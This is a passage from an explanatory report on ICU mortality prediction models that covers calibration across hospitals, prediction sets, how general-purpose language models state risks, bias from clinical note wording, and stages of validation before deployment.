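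Two other models trained on Boston patients also exaggerated the differences in risk between eICU patients. In the same study, a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, had a slope of 0.84. *Association of early chloride-bicarbonate joint phenotypes with in-hospital mortality* trained a regression on structured data from Boston sepsis patients, and the regression had a slope of 0.85 on 23,824 eICU stays.

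An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained models on structured data from three Dutch hospitals to predict whether patients would die or be readmitted to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They tested each model at the other hospitals, deliberately without recalibrating it. The table shows the average predicted risk for patients at one of the three hospitals, Amsterdam University Medical Center.

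| Training hospital | All patients | After cardiac surgery | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad, Rotterdam | 6.8% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| OLVG, Amsterdam | 10.0% | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Amsterdam University Medical Center | 5.8% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Observed risk | 5.9% | 2.2% | 9.2% |

Maasstad does not perform cardiac surgery, and its model overestimated the risk of cardiac surgery patients almost threefold while underestimating everyone else's. These errors partly cancelled out, so its predictions were only slightly too high on average. Lowering them all to correct the average would have made the underestimates worse. A hospital that recalibrates a model should therefore check the result separately for its main types of patient.

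ELDER-ICU shows that one good validation result does not guarantee good results elsewhere. The model predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients aged 65 or over, using structured data that include any limits on resuscitation. *Illness severity assessment of older adults in critical illness* reported the original external validation on American patients, in which the number of deaths was 0.99 times the number predicted. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) then tested the model at 12 centres in four countries in *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment*. The AUROC was between 0.804 and 0.864 in the United States and Austria, 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China.

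Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration across the centres, but at the Asian sites the model also had a problem ranking patients by risk, which recalibration cannot fix. Retraining the model there raised the AUROC by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China. Continuing the original training with local data also helped at most centres.

Calibration may vary so much between sites partly because their patients differ. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) used structured data from six surgical centres in the United States, Europe and Japan to predict whether bowel cancer that had spread to the liver would return after surgery. The more the test patients differed from the training patients in their characteristics and outcomes, the worse the models' calibration. A model may therefore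 pass its only external test just because the test patients resembled its training patients.

Simple severity scores have the same problem. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* tested a short mortality score on patients admitted in 2023 in 13 countries, and found that it ranked patients by risk acceptably but that its calibration varied between national and regional registries. Cox, Wiersema and colleagues (2023), in *External Validation of Mortality Prediction Models for Critical Illness Reveals Preserved Discrimination*, found that models kept their ranking ability but were poorly calibrated. Text-based models must also handle differences in writing style, so there is little reason to expect their percentages to stay accurate without local recalibration.

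### Prediction sets and abstaining

A single percentage does not show how uncertain the model's own estimate is. One alternative is a prediction set, a list of outcomes that should include the true one for, say, 90 per cent of patients. A method called conformal prediction builds these sets from any model's probabilities:

1. For each patient in a separate calibration group, take the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. For a survivor, this is the predicted risk of death.
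2. Find the threshold that 90 per cent of these numbers do not exceed.
3. For a new patient, include "dies" if the predicted chance of survival is no higher than the threshold, and "survives" if the predicted risk of death is no higher than the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.4, a patient with a 30 per cent risk gets the set "survives". Only patients with a risk of at least 60 per cent get a set that includes "dies". Depending on the threshold, some patients get both outcomes or neither.

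The 90 per cent is an average over all patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble the calibration group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach by predicting death in hospital from structured data from the first day in intensive care. The study used 82 eICU hospitals, with different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. In one version, based on gradient boosting, the sets included the true outcome for 89.5 per cent of patients overall, but for only 16.1 per cent of those who died. Fewer than 11 per cent of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and still come close to the 90 per cent target.

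Calibrating separately by predicted risk and by outcome raised the figure for deaths to 90.8 per cent. But for 63.7 per cent of patients, the sets then included both death and survival, which gives a clinician no information about which to expect.

Prediction sets also depend on the model's calibration. When You and colleagues multiplied all the predicted odds by four and reset the threshold, the sets covered 59 per cent of deaths, compared with 2 per cent when they divided the odds by four. The AUROC was identical and overall coverage hardly changed, so a hospital could not have detected the difference from either measure.

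Coverage also varied between hospitals. You et al. tried separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement in their record, to bring coverage closer to 90 per cent in both groups. For a logistic regression, this reduced the larger of the two groups' coverage errors by 1.9 percentage points when they pooled the test hospitals, but by only about 0.45 points on average within single hospitals. In the pooled data, coverage that was too low at one hospital had cancelled out coverage that was too high at another.

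A model can also abstain when a prediction is too uncertain, but the patients left without a prediction are often the ones who die. In the six-hour study, one version of the model estimated its own uncertainty. As data accumulated, that uncertainty fell for survivors but stayed high for patients who died. Patients with the most uncertain predictions were up to 4.9 times as likely to die.

The results of Bakumenko and colleagues suggest a similar drawback. In their test, notes and vital signs conflicted for 16 per cent of patients, and 28 per cent of those patients died. A model that abstained in these cases would have given no prediction for about two in five of the patients who died.

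Abstaining only for unusual patients withholds fewer predictions, but it also catches fewer unreliable ones. Dam and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct each patient's structured data, so that a large reconstruction error meant the patient was unlike those in the training data. All their models ranked patients less well in the 1 per cent with the highest errors. But at Amsterdam University Medical Center, the models from the other hospitals were less accurate than the local one across most of the range of reconstruction errors, including for patients whose data looked ordinary. A warning based on this error would have missed most of that loss of accuracy.

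## Can a general-purpose language model simply be asked for the risk?

A clinician can paste a patient's notes into a chatbot and ask for the chance that the patient will die in hospital. The chatbot gives a percentage, as a trained risk model does, but it arrives at that percentage differently, and in several tests the percentage was far too high.

### Where the number comes from

A trained model gets its percentages from outcomes. Suppose 100 patients in the training data have identical notes and 30 of them die. Training usually looks for the predicted risk p that makes this quantity, the log loss, as small as possible:

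loss = −30 × log(p) − 70 × log(1 − p)

The minimum is where 30 ÷ p = 70 ÷ (1 − p), which gives p = 0.30, the share of patients who died. So unless the team balanced the data, the percentages match the death rate at the training hospital.

Researchers can also get a probability from a general-purpose model that has had no training on local patients, by asking a yes-or-no question. Before writing each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

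probability of "Yes" = exp(score of "Yes") ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.30, the researchers ignore the other tokens and take the risk to be 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 67 per cent. But this figure measures how likely the model is to write "Yes" rather than "No" after that particular prompt. Asking about a "high risk" of death instead of a "risk" could change the figure, even though the patient's chance of dying stays the same.

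A language model generates a probability such as "35%" in the same way as any other text, without comparing it with the outcomes of similar patients. The same note can imply different risks in different units, but the model has no information about the unit's death rate unless the prompt includes it. Adding that rate might help, but nothing ensures that the model adjusts its answer by the right amount.

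### Stated risks for patients with brain haemorrhage

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities stated by a language model with those from XGBoost, a gradient boosting model. They used the records of 1,451 adults in intensive care at three hospitals after a spontaneous brain haemorrhage. They trained XGBoost on 1,016 of these patients and tested both models on the other 435, of whom 86 (19.7 per cent) died in hospital. The split was random, so the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients.

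Neither model received clinical notes. The input was 18 structured variables from admission to intensive care, such as the pupils' reaction to light, consciousness scores and the use of blood-pressure drugs. In March 2026 the team gave GPT-5.3 Instant these variables for all 435 patients in one batch, through the ChatGPT website, and asked for a probability of death between 0 and 1 for each. They tried a plain request, one with example patients, one with an instruction to reason step by step, and one with both.

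The numbers of flagged patients in this table were calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities. The best cut-off is the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | AUROC | Deaths flagged at 0.5 (of 86) | Survivors flagged at 0.5 (of 349) | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tree model | 0.913 | 50 | 17 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.3, plain request | 0.874 | 83 | 154 | 0.86 |
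| GPT-5.3, examples | 0.861 | 85 | 216 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.3, reasoning | 0.868 | 77 | 123 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.3, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 77 | 115 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.3 ranked patients fairly well for a model with no local training. The trained model did better by 0.04 to 0.05, but it had the advantage of learning from data from the same three hospitals. The study does not show which model would do better at a fourth hospital.

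The percentages differed much more than the rankings. At a cut-off of 0.5, the plain request gave a sensitivity of 0.965 and a specificity of 0.560, compared with 0.581 and 0.951 for the trained model. Kuo and colleagues did not formally test calibration, and they warn against treating these figures as direct evidence of poor calibration. Their results still put a lower limit on the error. With the plain request, GPT-5.3 gave about 149 patients a risk of roughly 86 per cent or more. If those risks had been accurate, at least 128 of these patients would have died, but 65 (44 per cent) did.

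The example patients in the prompts had all died, which may have raised the model's risk estimates. With the examples alone, the model flagged 62 more survivors than with the plain request. The team ran each prompt only once, so some of the differences between prompts may be random variation.

### Yes-or-no answers from real notes

In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o all the intensive care notes from the first 24 hours for Boston patients with acute kidney failure admitted through the emergency department. They asked the model to answer "Yes" if the note suggested a risk of death in hospital and "No" if it did not. They ran the prompt 30 times per patient and recorded the token probabilities.

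GPT-4o answered "Yes" for 93 per cent of the patients who died, but also for 87 per cent of those who survived. The sample was balanced so that about half the patients died, and 52 per cent of the patients flagged with a "Yes" died. In the original group, where 19.3 per cent died, the same error rates would make about 20 per cent of the flags correct, hardly better than flagging everyone. The prompt partly explains this, because nearly every patient in intensive care with failing kidneys is at some risk of death, so "Yes" is defensible even for those who survive.

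GPT-4o's errors were also related to the length of the notes. Survivors it wrongly flagged had an average of 1,812 tokens of notes, compared with 922 for survivors it correctly cleared and 461 for patients whose deaths it missed. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues found many mentions of sepsis, intubation and blood products in the long notes of wrongly flagged survivors, along with radiology reports that listed serious conditions as possibilities. A unit that writes more about each patient might therefore get more alarms from the same model.

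*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a similar tendency. Four models (Gemini, Llama, GPT-4 and R1) used clinical data to sort 70 patients from one centre into low, intermediate and high risk of death in hospital. They put more patients in the high-risk group than APACHE II did, and the death rate in those groups was lower than APACHE II predicted. This is weak evidence about calibration because the sample was small and the models gave no percentages.

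The researchers also ran the test with added discharge summaries from earlier hospital admissions, which could not reveal how the current stay ended. But the summaries made the comparison with APACHE II less fair, because they gave the language models a medical history that the score did not use. Any benefit would also be limited to patients with a previous admission on record. Only Gemini identified a low-risk group, and only with the summaries. Three of the models gave fairly consistent answers when the researchers repeated the question, though consistency does not show that the answers were correct.

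### One agent or several

Some developers split the work between several agents, each a copy of a language model with its own role or its own part of the record. In *AgentRx*, Al Jorf and Shamout (2026) tested whether this helps, using Boston patients in MIMIC-IV. They predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care, with 4,925 test cases and small models of seven to eight billion parameters. The text included a patient summary from the discharge note, limited to age, sex and history from before the intensive care stay so that it would not reveal the outcome. The full input added radiology reports, a chest X-ray and 17 vital signs and other measurements.

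The table shows the AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) of a trained model and three of the four language models in predicting death in hospital. Qwen is a general model, while HuatuoGPT and LLaVA-Med have extra medical training.

| Input | Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Trained model (BioBERT) | 0.680 | 0.006 |
| Summary only | Qwen | 0.667 | 0.025 |
| Summary only | HuatuoGPT | 0.692 | 0.166 |
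| Summary only | LLaVA-Med | 0.642 | 0.755 |
| All data | Trained model (MedPatch) | 0.877 | 0.019 |
| All data | Qwen, one agent | 0.756 | 0.023 |
| All data | Qwen, several agents voting | 0.748 | 0.111 |
| All data | Qwen, several agents debating | 0.631 | 0.091 |
| All data | HuatuoGPT, one agent | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| All data | HuatuoGPT, several agents voting | 0.711 | 0.050 |
| All data | LLaVA-Med, one agent | 0.741 | 0.835 |

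With the short summary alone, the language models ranked patients about as well as the trained model. With all the data, the trained model ranked them far better. Most of Qwen's improvement with the extra data came from the radiology reports, which raised its AUROC from 0.671 to 0.732. Adding the measurements increased it further, to 0.756.

Given all the data, LLaVA-Med and Qwen ranked patients almost equally well, but LLaVA-Med's percentages were off by an average of more than 80 points. Since most patients survived, it must have given nearly everyone a risk close to 100 per cent. Qwen's error was low for death, but its ECE was 0.411 when it was asked, with the same types of data, whether a stay would last more than seven days.

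Al Jorf and Shamout's results only partly support their conclusion that single agents are better calibrated than groups. It holds when Qwen predicts death, but when Qwen predicts stays longer than seven days, the vote had an ECE of 0.046 and the single agent 0.411. HuatuoGPT's results are mixed even for death. With the summary, X-ray and radiology reports but no measurements, its single agent had an ECE of 0.269 and the vote 0.014. The results on ranking are more consistent, since almost no group method beat the best single agent using the same model. Debate added little for Qwen because its agents agreed in the first round in every case.

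Revising an answer can also push the risk up. Yesil (2026), in *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk*, summarises a medRxiv preprint in which specialist agents reviewed and updated each other's risk scores for intensive care patients. The researchers compared this with a simpler system of fixed voting:

- On 1,607 cases from eICU, the agents revised their decisions in 84 per cent of cases, and the average risk rose by 8.1 percentage points.
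- On 1,607 cases from a dataset called ICU-2012, they revised 56 per cent, and the average rose by 5.4 points.
- Of the 761 risks that crossed the decision threshold, 757 moved towards predicting death.

The revisions did not clearly improve the AUROC or AUPRC. The revised answers listed more evidence for the prediction but acknowledged evidence against it less often, by 22 percentage points in eICU. eICU has no free-text notes, so this did not test how agents handle clinical notes. A higher average risk could be an improvement if the first answers were too low, but Yesil's summary does not give the death rates needed to check.

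More elaborate systems sometimes do better. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) compared a monitoring system called ICUGuardian with single language models on questions about intensive care patients. Overprediction, inappropriate escalation or a major omission occurred in 1.5 per cent of ICUGuardian's answers and in 4.8 to 20.4 per cent of the single models' answers. These error rates do not measure whether events given a 30 per cent risk happen about 30 per cent of the time.

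### When the bedside record and the measurements disagree

*CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIMIC-DOS, a dataset of intensive care patients in Boston who seemed comfortable but had low blood pressure. Each patient had a pain score of zero and was neither agitated nor deeply sedated, but had spent more than five minutes of the past hour with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, a level that usually worries clinicians. The models predicted whether the patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, would rise by at least two points within 12 hours. The reassuring signs came from bedside scores rather than free text, so the dataset gives only indirect evidence about notes that contradict measurements.

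The team tested three language models on 1,000 cases, half of which worsened. GPT-OSS flagged 20 per cent of the patients who got worse and 17 per cent of those who did not. The corresponding figures were 94 and 93 per cent for LLaDA, and 38 and 40 per cent for Qwen, which was a newer and larger version than the one in AgentRx. All three did about as well as guessing, but in a hospital GPT-OSS would raise few alarms and LLaDA would raise one for nearly every patient.

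The team's own method, in which GPT-5 supplied general guidance and GPT-OSS processed the patient's data, flagged 52 per cent of patients who got worse and 43 per cent of those who did not. Only 8.7 per cent of all eligible cases got worse, and at that rate about 10 per cent of the method's flags would be correct. The main results cover only conflicting cases, so they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the conflict and how much from the task itself.

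### Prompts and versions

A hospital can recalibrate a language model's stated probabilities on local outcomes, as it can with a trained model's output, but the adjustment is valid only for the prompt and model version that produced them. In the brain-haemorrhage study, adding examples to the reasoning prompt moved the best cut-off from 0.88 to 0.74, so a hospital using the first cut-off for its alarm would have had to reset it.

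No style of prompt was reliably better. Asking GPT-5.3 to reason step by step made it flag fewer survivors. But in AgentRx, a similar instruction worsened HuatuoGPT's predictions of death when it had all the data, raising its ECE from 0.049 to 0.306 and lowering its AUROC from 0.762 to 0.697.

The model can also change without the user noticing. Kuo and colleagues could not see exactly which version the ChatGPT website was using, so nobody can repeat their test precisely. A hospital would need a version that the supplier agrees to keep fixed, and would have to retest and recalibrate before moving to a new one.

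### Do newer or fine-tuned models close the gap?

General-purpose models looked competitive in earlier tests partly because researchers compared them with clinical scores or doctors. The scoping review *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* reports that GPT-4, using tabulated data, reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Swiss patients after cardiac arrest, compared with 0.83 for clinical scores. Another review, *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted which patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube within 48 hours. Its AUROC was 0.82, comparable to that of specialist doctors and well above the 0.66 of non-specialists. Neither result shows how GPT-4 would compare with a good model trained on local data.

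*ClinicRealm*, a benchmark by Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) that was later updated with models from 2025, reports the most favourable result for newer models. DeepSeek-R1 predicted death in hospital from Boston notes in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.976, without any training on the task. GatorTron, the best of the benchmark's older language models fine-tuned on outcomes, reached 0.915.

This result probably overstates how well the models can forecast death. Zhu and colleagues used notes "from the admission", and the only notes in MIMIC-IV are discharge summaries and radiology reports. If the input included discharge summaries, the test measured how well a model recognises a death that the text describes. Al Jorf and Shamout, who removed everything after the patient's history, got no more than 0.700 from the summaries, although their models were also much smaller. Predicting readmission within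 30 days is a fairer use of a discharge summary, and the newer models also did better on that task, with an AUROC of up to 0.876 against 0.760. Zhu and colleagues measured how well the models ranked patients for both outcomes, but not calibration.

Extra medical training teaches a model to answer medical questions, but it is not a substitute for training on outcomes. Zhu and colleagues found that medical training may give no advantage in predicting risk, and LLaVA-Med, which had such training, gave the worst percentages in AgentRx. General-purpose models may be most useful where outcome data are scarce. On structured data, Zhu and colleagues found that the best of them often beat conventional models trained on only ten patients, but usually did not beat those trained on the full dataset.

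Having a clinician check each answer may not catch the errors. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), three intensive care clinicians reviewed an agent's survival predictions for 72 Boston patients. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, and the agent's 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 cases. One clinician rated 93 per cent of all the predictions as at least defensible. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the clinicians had also predicted the outcome wrongly, so a wrong forecast that sounded reasonable could easily pass review.

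A safer design calculates the risk with a trained prediction model and uses the language model only to explain it. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, researchers trained a tree model on structured data from Boston intensive care patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested it on patients from 2020 to 2022. It predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.829. They then gave GPT-4o the predicted risk and each variable's contribution to it, and asked it to write the supporting information for clinicians. With this design, the predicted risk can be calibrated and monitored like that of any other trained model. The explanation still needs checking, because GPT-4o could describe the risk in a way that the data do not support.

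## Are the predictions less reliable for some groups of patients?

A model can rank patients well on average and still miss more deaths among women, Black patients or people who don't speak English. Rahman and colleagues found that their New York readmission model did worse for patients who were older, sicker or on government insurance. Clinical notes are another source of such differences because they record how staff treated and regarded a patient as well as how ill the patient was.

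### How unequal care gets into a prediction

Some patients may get shorter or later notes, perhaps because no relative is there to give a history or because staff visit the bedside less often. A model that links short notes to survival, as *ISeeU2* did, would underestimate the risk for patients with short notes. No model can use notes that staff finish after the prediction time.

A history taken through an interpreter can lose detail in a similar way. If the doctor writes only that a language barrier limited the history, the model gets no mention of chest pain that a patient without that barrier would have described.

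Writers can also cast doubt on a patient, for instance by writing "claims" or "insists" instead of "reports". The scoping review *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* describes a study in which physicians' notes about Black patients had up to 50 per cent higher odds of containing doubting or stigmatising language than notes about white patients. The gap was smaller in Boston intensive care, where Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, found words from a published list of stigmatising terms in 24.2 per cent of notes about Black patients and 22.4 per cent of notes about white patients. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, a study of maternity admissions, Black patients had higher odds of both stigmatising language and language that respected their preferences.

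Differences in treatment decisions can also make predictions less reliable for some groups. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, cite evidence that doctors assign "do not resuscitate" orders to Black and white patients at different rates. A model that relies on the term "dnr" in notes will miss more deaths in the group with fewer orders. If staff withdraw treatment earlier from one group, more of its patients die after any given note, and the model learns from the extra deaths as if the illness caused them.

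### Two early studies of Boston notes

The two best-known studies of bias in these notes date from 2020 and 2022 and used small models, but later work still builds on them.

*Hurtful Words* trained a BERT model on MIMIC-III notes and used it to predict death in hospital and 56 diagnoses, testing on other patients from the same Boston hospital. The predictions of death used the first 48 hours of nursing and physician notes plus age and severity scores. For each of the 57 tasks, the paper set one threshold for all patients and compared sensitivity between groups. For ethnicity and insurance, it compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most.

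| Group | Tasks with a significant difference in sensitivity | Of these, tasks where the group did better |
|---|---|---|
| Men (compared with women) | 13 | 8 |
| English speakers (compared with others) | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Medicare (public insurance, mainly for over-65s) | 33 | 28 |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 20 | 4 |

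With 57 tasks, about three differences would look significant by chance, so the counts for Black and white patients are weak evidence on their own. The insurance gaps are much more convincing, and probably come largely from the single threshold. The model flagged Medicare patients more often in 47 of the 51 tasks where flagging rates differed, so it caught more of their illnesses but also raised more false alarms. The same pattern explains why sensitivity was, surprisingly, usually better for people who did not speak English. The model flagged them more often, and its specificity for them was usually worse.

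In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could identify a patient's race from nursing notes after they had deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". They trained and tested models separately on 28,032 patients from the Boston hospital and 29,807 from a New York hospital. The AUROC for telling Black from white patients was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When they also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the Boston AUROC was still 0.73. Forty-two physicians who were shown ten of the Boston notes identified the race correctly 54 per cent of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. A clinician checking the model's input would therefore be unlikely to notice that it revealed race.

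Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients. Others are harder to justify. "Reddened" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) pointed to white patients, possibly because nurses miss skin damage on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64 per cent of white patients and 50 per cent of Black patients, while "family members" appeared for 14 and 22 per cent. Mahendra and colleagues found that the word stem "famili" was among the strongest predictors of death in their San Francisco model, so a visit recorded as "family members" could raise a woman's predicted risk when the same visit recorded as "husband" would not.

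A model that can infer race will not necessarily make biased predictions. To test when it would, Adam and colleagues combined real notes from 4,028 Boston adults with an invented treatment decision that favoured white patients. They trained a model to recommend the treatment, again without explicit mention of race. When white patients in the training data were 10 percentage points more likely to be treated, the model's recommendations differed by 3 points. When the gap in the training data was 30 points, the recommendations differed by nearly 10.

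Newer work suggests that clues to patients' race persist in larger models and in text written by AI. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) identified internal features of two Gemma 2 language models that predict race from accounts of hospital stays in Boston. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a simple classifier based on word counts inferred race better than chance from AI-generated hospital summaries, even though the summaries rarely mentioned race. The researchers think the clues lie in illnesses, medications, social history and patterns of care.

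### When the wording changes the answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network from scratch on MIMIC-III notes to predict death during the stay, then tested it on other notes from the same hospital. When they added "Pt is an African American" to every test note, the share of deaths the model identified fell from 46.3 to 40.6 per cent. Adding "Pt is a Caucasian" lowered it only to 46.0 per cent.

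They then deleted the listed stigmatising words and retrained the network. The table gives its F1 score on notes from the first 24 hours. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and the score here appears to be an average over deaths and survivors.

| Words removed | F1, Black patients | F1, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| All listed words | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Listed words by clinicians who shared patients with many colleagues | 68.7 | 64.0 |

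Removing all the words closed the gap, although the score for white patients fell slightly. The paper presents the last row as the best result, but there the 3-point gap has become a gap of almost 5 points in the other direction. The gap shifted this much when the paper changed whose words were removed, which suggests that the scores for Black patients are unstable.

Stigmatising wording also affects recent general-purpose models. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They kept the medical facts the same and changed only the tone, for example by replacing "still has 10/10 pain" with a sentence saying the patient "is insisting" on that score. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less intensive treatment, and more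 sentences shifted them further. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's stated race, sex or age. The study tested treatment choices for invented patients outside intensive care, so it does not show how much a predicted risk of death would change.

Swapping the race in a note and finding no change in the prediction seems to be a weak test of fairness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes a related limitation of its own audit, which used explicit labels and first names but not dialect, address, insurance or social history.

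### How equal AUROCs hide missed deaths

Two groups can have the same AUROC even when the predicted risks are right in one and too low in the other. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 100 die in each group. The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but its predicted odds of death for every patient in group B are half what they should be, perhaps because their notes contain less detail.

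| Patients in each group | Deaths in each group | Predicted risk, group A | Predicted risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 25% |
| 150 | 30 | 20% | 11% |
| 750 | 30 | 4% | 2% |

The AUROC is 0.77 in both groups. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent, it flags 70 of the 100 patients who die in group A but only 40 of those who die in group B. Checking calibration separately in each group would reveal the problem.

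A model's sensitivity can differ between groups even when its percentages are correct. Suppose that in group C, 25 patients have a 40 per cent risk, 100 have a 20 per cent risk and 875 have a 4 per cent risk, and the model predicts all of these correctly. Then 65 patients would be expected to die, and the same threshold would catch 30 of them, or 46 per cent. To catch as large a share as in group A, the hospital would have to flag some patients with a 4 per cent risk in group C while ignoring patients with the same risk in group A. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold when the outcome is more common in one group than another.

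### What each remedy costs

The case for **removing words** rests mainly on *Echoes of Biases*, but its word list includes terms with clinical meaning, such as "narcotics", "refused" and "combative". One patient in that study had fallen down steps, lost consciousness and woken up "very combative". Deleting the word raised his predicted risk from 48 to 60 per cent, and he did die. But agitation after a head injury is a warning sign, so a better model would have learned to treat the word as one. A language model can take context into account better than a word list can. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a fine-tuned model classified Boston intensive care notes with 97.2 per cent accuracy and notes from a Wisconsin health system with 97.9 per cent. Detecting stigmatising language is easier than neutralising its effect, though. Huang and colleagues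 found that having models rewrite the notes neutrally before choosing a treatment helped less than asking them to reason for longer.

Hiding race is also difficult. When *Hurtful Words* trained its model to discard information about sex instead, the number of tasks with a significant sensitivity gap fell only from 13 to 9. Instructions can also backfire. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) used a general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, to predict death in hospital for 13,546 Boston patients from structured data recorded on the first day, without notes.

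| Prompt | AUROC | Deaths missed, white patients | Deaths missed, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.806 | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use age, sex or ethnicity | 0.791 | 30.9% | 23.5% |
| Shown a similar past case that the model got wrong | 0.873 | 25.3% | 24.8% |

Telling the model to ignore these characteristics made it miss more deaths in both groups and widened the gap. Including past cases in the prompt almost closed the gap, but mostly because the model missed more deaths among Black patients. The results for that prompt are also inconsistent. The paper gives an overall sensitivity of 85 per cent, meaning the model missed 15 per cent of deaths, but reports that it missed about 26 per cent among both men and women.

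**Separate thresholds** can reduce missed deaths directly. In the example, a threshold of 8 per cent for group B would catch 70 deaths, as many as in group A. But staff would still see percentages that are too low, and in a case like group C they would treat patients with equal risk differently. **Recalibrating by group** corrects the percentages. Doubling the odds in group B would give the right risks and the right flags with a single threshold. It would not reduce missed deaths in group C, whose percentages are already right, so a hospital has to decide whether accurate risks matter more than missing the same share of deaths in each group. Both remedies require reliable records of each patient's group. In the data used by Zhang, Long and colleagues, 29 per cent of patients had their race recorded as "other".

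Changing the training data can shift a model's errors unexpectedly. Al Noman and colleagues gave some groups more weight when training a model on structured data from Boston intensive care, then tested it on other patients there. It predicted death with good accuracy and AUROC and raised few false alarms, but its median sensitivity across ethnic groups was about 0.15 to 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the other versions. Adding data does not reliably help either. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added Boston patients from other types of admission to the training data for a model that predicts death from structured data. The effect varied between racial groups, and in one case performance fell more for Hispanic patients than it improved for any other group.

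Hospitals can address the cause by improving the notes, for example by training nurses to recognise bruising on dark skin or prompting doctors to replace "insists" with "reports". This would benefit patients even without a model. But it takes staff time and cannot correct the old notes used to train the model, and the hospital has to test the model again after any change in how staff write.

### What one hospital can detect

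If a model correctly predicts 80 per cent of deaths in one group and 70 per cent in another, a hospital would need about 290 deaths in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If 10 per cent of patients die and the smaller group makes up a tenth of admissions, that requires about 29,000 admissions, which would take most units many years.

Even the Boston database is too small for many comparisons. The test set of Al Noman and colleagues had 4,400 stays but only 41 deaths among Black patients. With so few deaths, the 95 per cent range for a correction to that group's predicted odds would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.4 times the estimate, so recalibrating the group could make its predicted risks less accurate.

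When the team split the patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance together, the numbers were even smaller, with a median of five deaths per group across 30 groups. The model correctly predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare and two of five among Black women in the "other" insurance category. The second result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 12 to 77 per cent, so it neither establishes nor rules out a problem.

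To include more patients from small groups, a hospital can combine several years of data or work with other hospitals, but pooling can hide errors that cancel out between sites. It should therefore publish the number of deaths and the range of uncertainty for every group, including groups too small for a firm conclusion. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether "no significant difference" only means that too few patients died to detect one.

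## How should a model be tested before it is used?

A hospital considering a text-based risk model needs to know whether the predicted risks are accurate for its own patients and whether clinicians make better decisions when they see them. The hospital can test only accuracy on old records, but that test is cheap and cannot harm anyone, so it makes sense to start there and to stop if the model fails.

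| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Define the decision, the moment and the users | Which patients, outcome and threshold to test | Anything about accuracy |
| Rebuild the input as it exists at that moment | Whether notes arrive in time, and for how many patients | Whether the model predicts well from them |
| Temporal validation | Whether accuracy lasts as patients and notes change | Whether the model works at another hospital |
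| External validation | Whether the model can work outside its training hospital | Whether it will work at the next hospital |
| Local validation on past patients | Ranking and calibration where staff will use the model | Whether the live software supplies the same notes |
| Silent trial | Number of flags, missing or late notes, accuracy on current patients | How clinicians respond |
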